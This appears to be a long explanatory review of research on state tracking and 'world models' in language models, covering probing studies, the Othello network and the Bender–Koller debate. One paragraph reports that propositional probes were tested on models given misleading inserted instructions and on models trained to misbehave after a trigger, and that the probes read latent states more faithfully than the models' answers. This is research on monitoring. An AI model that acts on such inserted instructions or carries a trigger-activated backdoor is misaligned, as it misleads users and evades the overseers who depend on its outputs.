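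Replacing the objects with invented words such as "gallel" changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models were not relying on where people usually keep things. But the stories are a less demanding test than the boxes. Every question is about the location of one object, and in the published examples the last sentence to mention that object also names its final location, so a model can answer by finding that sentence, without combining several changes. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and could not reread it while answering, whereas a model can use every word of the text.

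Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the earlier tests made code seem more necessary than it is, because tracking numbered boxes is a bit like executing a program. They could not settle this, because Pythia's training data also included some code. They found that training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions improved their answers to direct questions by up to 52.4 points but did not similarly improve their choices between continuations. A model that answers a question wrongly may therefore still have information that affects the probabilities it assigns to text.

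Drożdż and Heilbron did not let the models write out any reasoning, though doing so makes a large difference for many models. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line repeatedly swapping places, then asked whether one person was to the left or right of another. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 100% with no swaps to 54% after two, which is close to guessing. With written reasoning, it scored between 72% and 90% on one to ten swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 90% either way, while GPT-3.5 was close to guessing after four swaps even with written reasoning.

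Newer models have continued to improve. In one text-only test in *MET-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18.8% without written reasoning and 81.2% with it, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 97%.

Li and colleagues proposed that a model represents the current state in its vectors as it processes a text. A correct answer is weaker evidence for this hypothesis when the model writes down the state after each step, because it can then reread the last state it wrote and needs to work out only one change at a time.

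However, writing out the working is not always enough. *PetriBench* (2026) tests models on abstract systems that change state step by step, which are further from ordinary language than boxes or stories. Turning off the internal reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol normally does before answering lowered its accuracy almost to the baseline. The model could still write long derivations in its answer, some as long as those it wrote with internal reasoning on, but its accuracy did not recover.

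## How later models track state, and what the world-model debate takes from the study

In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Li, Nye and Andreas attribute the models' predictions partly to "implicit simulation of entity state". Simulation suggests working through events in order and updating the state after each one, but they did not test for this. Their probe read the beakers' states from a finished encoding, which an encoder could have produced in several ways. Two later studies examined how models get to the final state.

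### Combining actions in groups

Belinda Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a task consisting only of state changes. A model reads a sequence of permutations, which are instructions for rearranging a row of objects, and gives the order of the objects after each one. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations, with either three or five objects. Many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating a Boolean expression, reduce to the five-object version.

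These models compute in layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A model that applied one permutation per layer would need about a hundred layers for a hundred permutations. Grouping them is much quicker. Take three objects in the order ABC and four instructions: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. Applied one at a time, they give

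$$ABC \to BAC \to BCA \to CBA \to CAB.$$

A model that works in groups starts by combining neighbouring instructions. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two moves the first object to the end, so the four instructions become two identical moves. The next layer combines those into a single move, which takes the last object to the front and turns ABC into CAB. This calculation doesn't use CBA, the order after three instructions. Each layer doubles the number of instructions combined, so seven layers are enough for a hundred. The intermediate vectors hold combined changes, which Li, Guo and Andreas call "maps from initial to final states", rather than a running record of the state.

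Some models also learned a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. If three objects start in the order ABC, an even number of swaps always produces ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number always produces BAC, ACB or CBA. A model can therefore rule out three of the six possible orders just by counting swaps, and it needs the grouping procedure only to choose among the other three.

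Every model that learned the task showed signs of one procedure or the other, and Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Changing only the order of the training data could change which procedure a model learned. The length of the sequences for which probes recovered the correct order grew roughly exponentially with layer depth, as grouping predicts. In models with the shortcut, probes could also read the parity from early layers. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training, and they often still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong.

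Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a model could show all these signs and still use a more complicated mechanism. During training, they also gave the models the correct order after every permutation. The experiment therefore shows what a network can learn to compute with that help, but leaves open whether it would learn the same thing from ordinary text. Nor do they settle whether models use these procedures for situations described in natural language.

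### Waiting for the question

Tang and colleagues used the boxes task with descriptions in English. They examined CodeLlama 13B's vector for the last word before its answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of linear probes to recover the whole world state from this vector by predicting which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. They trained a second set to predict only whether each object was in the box being asked about.

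For objects the text had mentioned, the whole-world probes stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). Other probes could tell which objects the text had mentioned. The vector thus seems to carry an unsorted list of objects and the contents of the queried box. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

The score of 0.9 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.86 a probe would get by always answering "no", because only about one mentioned object in seven is in any given box. Tang and colleagues give more informative figures in an appendix. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they reported were really there. This is far better than guessing, since there are a hundred candidate objects and a box holds at most three.

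Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers what it needs all at once, when the question arrives. Updating a box's contents each time the text mentioned the box would have been closer to the file cards of dynamic semantics, but when the researchers probed the box numbers in the earlier sentences, they found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of those the probes reported were correct. The model also did not seem to apply the operations one after another in successive layers, since that should have put a box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents, and probes found both at about the same depth.

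CodeLlama relies on a removal signal at the object's name. This signal lowers the object's chance of appearing in any answer, which explains the missing pill when two boxes each contain one. When the researchers erased the signal at the most effective layer, the pill reappeared in the answer in 73% of those failures. Erasing it fixed only 24% of the failures in which someone had put a removed object back, because those cases also require the model to get the order of events right. The signal at the box number, which the model does not use, weakens as the text gets longer.

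Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from the permutation models because the box instructions name the objects. A model can find "Put the watch into Box 1" at the end and read the answer from it. By contrast, the objects that "Swap the first two" affects depend on everything that came before.

The contrast with 2021 may come partly from how the models process text. In BART and T5, a later instruction can change the vectors at a beaker's first description. CodeLlama and Llama process text from left to right, so later text can't change the vectors at an earlier mention of Box 1. This explanation is an inference from how the models are built, since neither study compared the two kinds on the same task. Differences in training and task could matter as much. The 2021 models had been fine-tuned to write a next instruction that might involve any beaker, so keeping track of all seven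 could help them. CodeLlama had no such training and was asked about only one box.

### Keeping what a goal requires

In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li, Cao and Cheung tested whether models keep only the facts their task requires. Their models read a description of objects in a row of containers and a target arrangement, then had to plan the moves to reach that arrangement. A model would need to know where every object is to predict the effect of any possible move, but it needs much less to choose the next move, such as which object to pick up and which way to go.

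After fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B solved 88% of the problems in one version of the task, compared with 3% when it had only seen examples in its prompt. The researchers then trained small two-layer networks to read facts from the vector that the model uses to produce its next word. These networks recovered the next object and its direction well, but very little about where all the objects were. On a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect recovery), fine-tuning raised the scores for several facts needed for the plan by about 40 to 70 points, and the score for the objects' locations by less than five.

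The probes could still recover the locations from the vectors at the objects' own names, with a score of about 96. Li, Nye and Andreas also looked for states at the objects' names. In these texts, though, an object's name usually stands close to its container's, so the probes might need only a record of the wording. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites a related argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may be unable to access the representations it forms from a text when it makes later predictions.

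Li, Cao and Cheung offer their account to reconcile the 2021 study's positive result with Kim and Schuster's negative one. The two results conflict less than Li, Cao and Cheung suggest, because the 2021 probe also failed on nearly all the beakers whose contents had changed without running out. But their account fits Alchemy quite well. A model that predicts the next instruction may get most of the benefit from tracking which beakers are empty, and little more from tracking exact volumes.

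### Building propositions from parts

The 2021 probe needed every candidate proposition written out as a sentence. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) builds propositions from smaller pieces. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", one probe finds the vectors that stand for names and another finds those that stand for countries. A measure scores how strongly each country's vector is bound to each name's, and the method pairs Laos with the highest-scoring name, Alice, to produce the proposition LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

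Feng and colleagues trained the probes for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, on simple template sentences about two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, with scores within 10% of those from questioning the model directly. The team then tested three conditions in which the model tended to answer wrongly: misleading instructions inserted into the text, training to misbehave after a trigger, and facts that contradicted gender stereotypes. In all three, the propositions decoded by the probes matched the text better than the model's answers did. According to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), direct questioning in the gender test worked well when the facts fitted the stereotype and much worse when they did not, while the probes were less affected.

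A model's vectors are sometimes no more accurate than its answers. In his 2024 talk, Andreas described a model, which he thought was GPT-J, that treated a woman named Anita as a nurse regardless of her biography. The vector at her name contained the same error as the output.

Feng and colleagues used texts that describe fixed facts, and they left changes of state to later work. Their result supports the 2021 hypothesis's claim that language models represent what a text has said, but not its claim that models update that representation after an action.

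### The comparison with Othello

Feng and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and a study of the board game Othello by Kenneth Li et al. for the hypothesis that language models represent their input in a latent world model. Li, Guo and Andreas also pair the two papers. In Othello, each move places a disc and flips some of the opponent's. Kenneth Li et al. trained a network only on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that after 20 million games, the network almost always predicted legal moves.

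Probes could then recover the board. The original probes were two-layer networks, but *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that a linear readout is over 99% accurate. According to *Large language models learn to represent the world*, Kenneth Li et al. also altered the model's internal vectors until the probes indicated a slightly different position, and the model then predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

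This is stronger evidence than Alchemy provided. The board changes with every move, so a probe can't do well by reporting the initial state. The intervention also changes chosen squares instead of transplanting the whole description of a drained beaker. But the network's inputs were game moves rather than natural language, and the game has one fixed set of rules under which the moves determine the whole board. Li, Cao and Cheung add that a list of the legal moves is nearly enough to reconstruct the position. A network that learned only what it needed to predict legal moves would therefore represent most of the board.

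The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* raises another doubt, that the Othello network relied partly on rules of thumb that do not always hold. A probe can recover the board correctly in nearly every test game even if the network computes it from many such rules.

### What people mean by a world model

Andreas was already using the heading "Language models as world models" in his slides in June 2021, when the study came out. By 2024 he claimed only that language models produce "rudimentary representations" of situations for some tasks, some of the time. He conceded that knowing which beakers had been the object of the word "empty" would be enough to predict many of the Alchemy states, though the word-level rules his group tried did not quite match the probe. He also doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between a very good model of how words relate and a simulator of the world they describe.

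Andreas suggested treating world models as a matter of degree. A map of the solar system shows where things are. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can also show where the planets will be later. Only a full physical simulation can show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. He placed language models generating ordinary text between maps and orreries, and thought they might rank higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

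Belinda Li is more confident in a recent summary, her abstract for a seminar at Argonne National Laboratory. She writes that language models "indeed build latent representations of world state" and learn structured models of the world, the user and themselves. She presents these as a basis for fixing failures such as hallucination. She gave a talk with nearly the same abstract at the University of Chicago in March 2026.

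Mitchell describes a wider and sharper disagreement in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained on it learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. She places Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun on the other side. Kambhampati attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval from their training data, and LeCun argued with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence.

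Gary Marcus makes a related case in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). He compares generative AI with older programs whose designers gave them explicit models, such as Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which updated its model of the game after every move. Marcus's complaint is about robustness, so to answer it, a probe would have to read the right board from a network in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones.

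According to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), a model with an incoherent picture of its domain can do well on one task and fail badly on a slightly different one. Quanta Magazine describes a network that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without learning a coherent street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed.

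Much of the argument comes from using the term "world model" for several things. Some of the evidence concerns stored knowledge of the real world. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points to vectors for colour words that mirror human colour perception, and to similar findings about geography. The 2021 study and the Othello study concern the current state of one situation, which a model must infer from its input. Li, Cao and Cheung's definition also requires the information needed to predict future states. Marcus also wants the model to be robust.

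A result can therefore satisfy one definition of a world model and fail another. Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose precise criteria for a network that represents the state of a world and computes its output through that representation, but leave the effects of actions to future work. CodeLlama's handling of removals is a problem mainly under the more demanding definitions, since the model still often represents the contents of the queried box.

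### Whether this answers Bender and Koller

Bender and Koller argued that text alone cannot teach a system meaning, because meaning relates language to something outside it. The 2021 results do count against the view that language models learn only statistics about which words occur together, because moving a beaker's vectors into another text changed the next instruction the model generated much as changing the beaker's contents would. The Othello results are better evidence that a network can learn to track a changing hidden state without seeing it.

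However, the researchers supplied the link between the vectors and the beakers. The 2021 probe only matches the story's vectors to the vectors of sentences such as "the third beaker has 2 green". The researchers knew that these sentences were about beakers and labelled them true or false. If someone replaced every word in the Alchemy texts with a code word and trained a new network on the result, one reader could take the code to describe liquid in beakers, and another could take it to describe money in accounts, with draining as withdrawal and pouring as transfer. As long as the amounts behaved in the same way, nothing in the network would favour either reading. BART's pretraining connects "beaker" only to other words, such as "glass" and "liquid".

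A defender of the 2021 study could reply that a probe only reveals a structure that is already there. The transplant experiment supports this, because it moved vectors directly, without the probe. The state of a beaker, or at least whether it was empty, affected the model without anyone interpreting the vectors. But it affected only the text the model wrote next, and the models had never perceived a beaker, just as the Othello network had never seen a board.

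How far this answers Bender and Koller depends on which of their two notions of meaning is meant. If conventional meaning involves testing sentences for truth, a decoded information state could play a small part in it, since some claims about the described beakers are true in that state and others are false. But the state is not enough to establish communicative intent, because a reader can know that the second beaker is empty without knowing why someone wanted it emptied.
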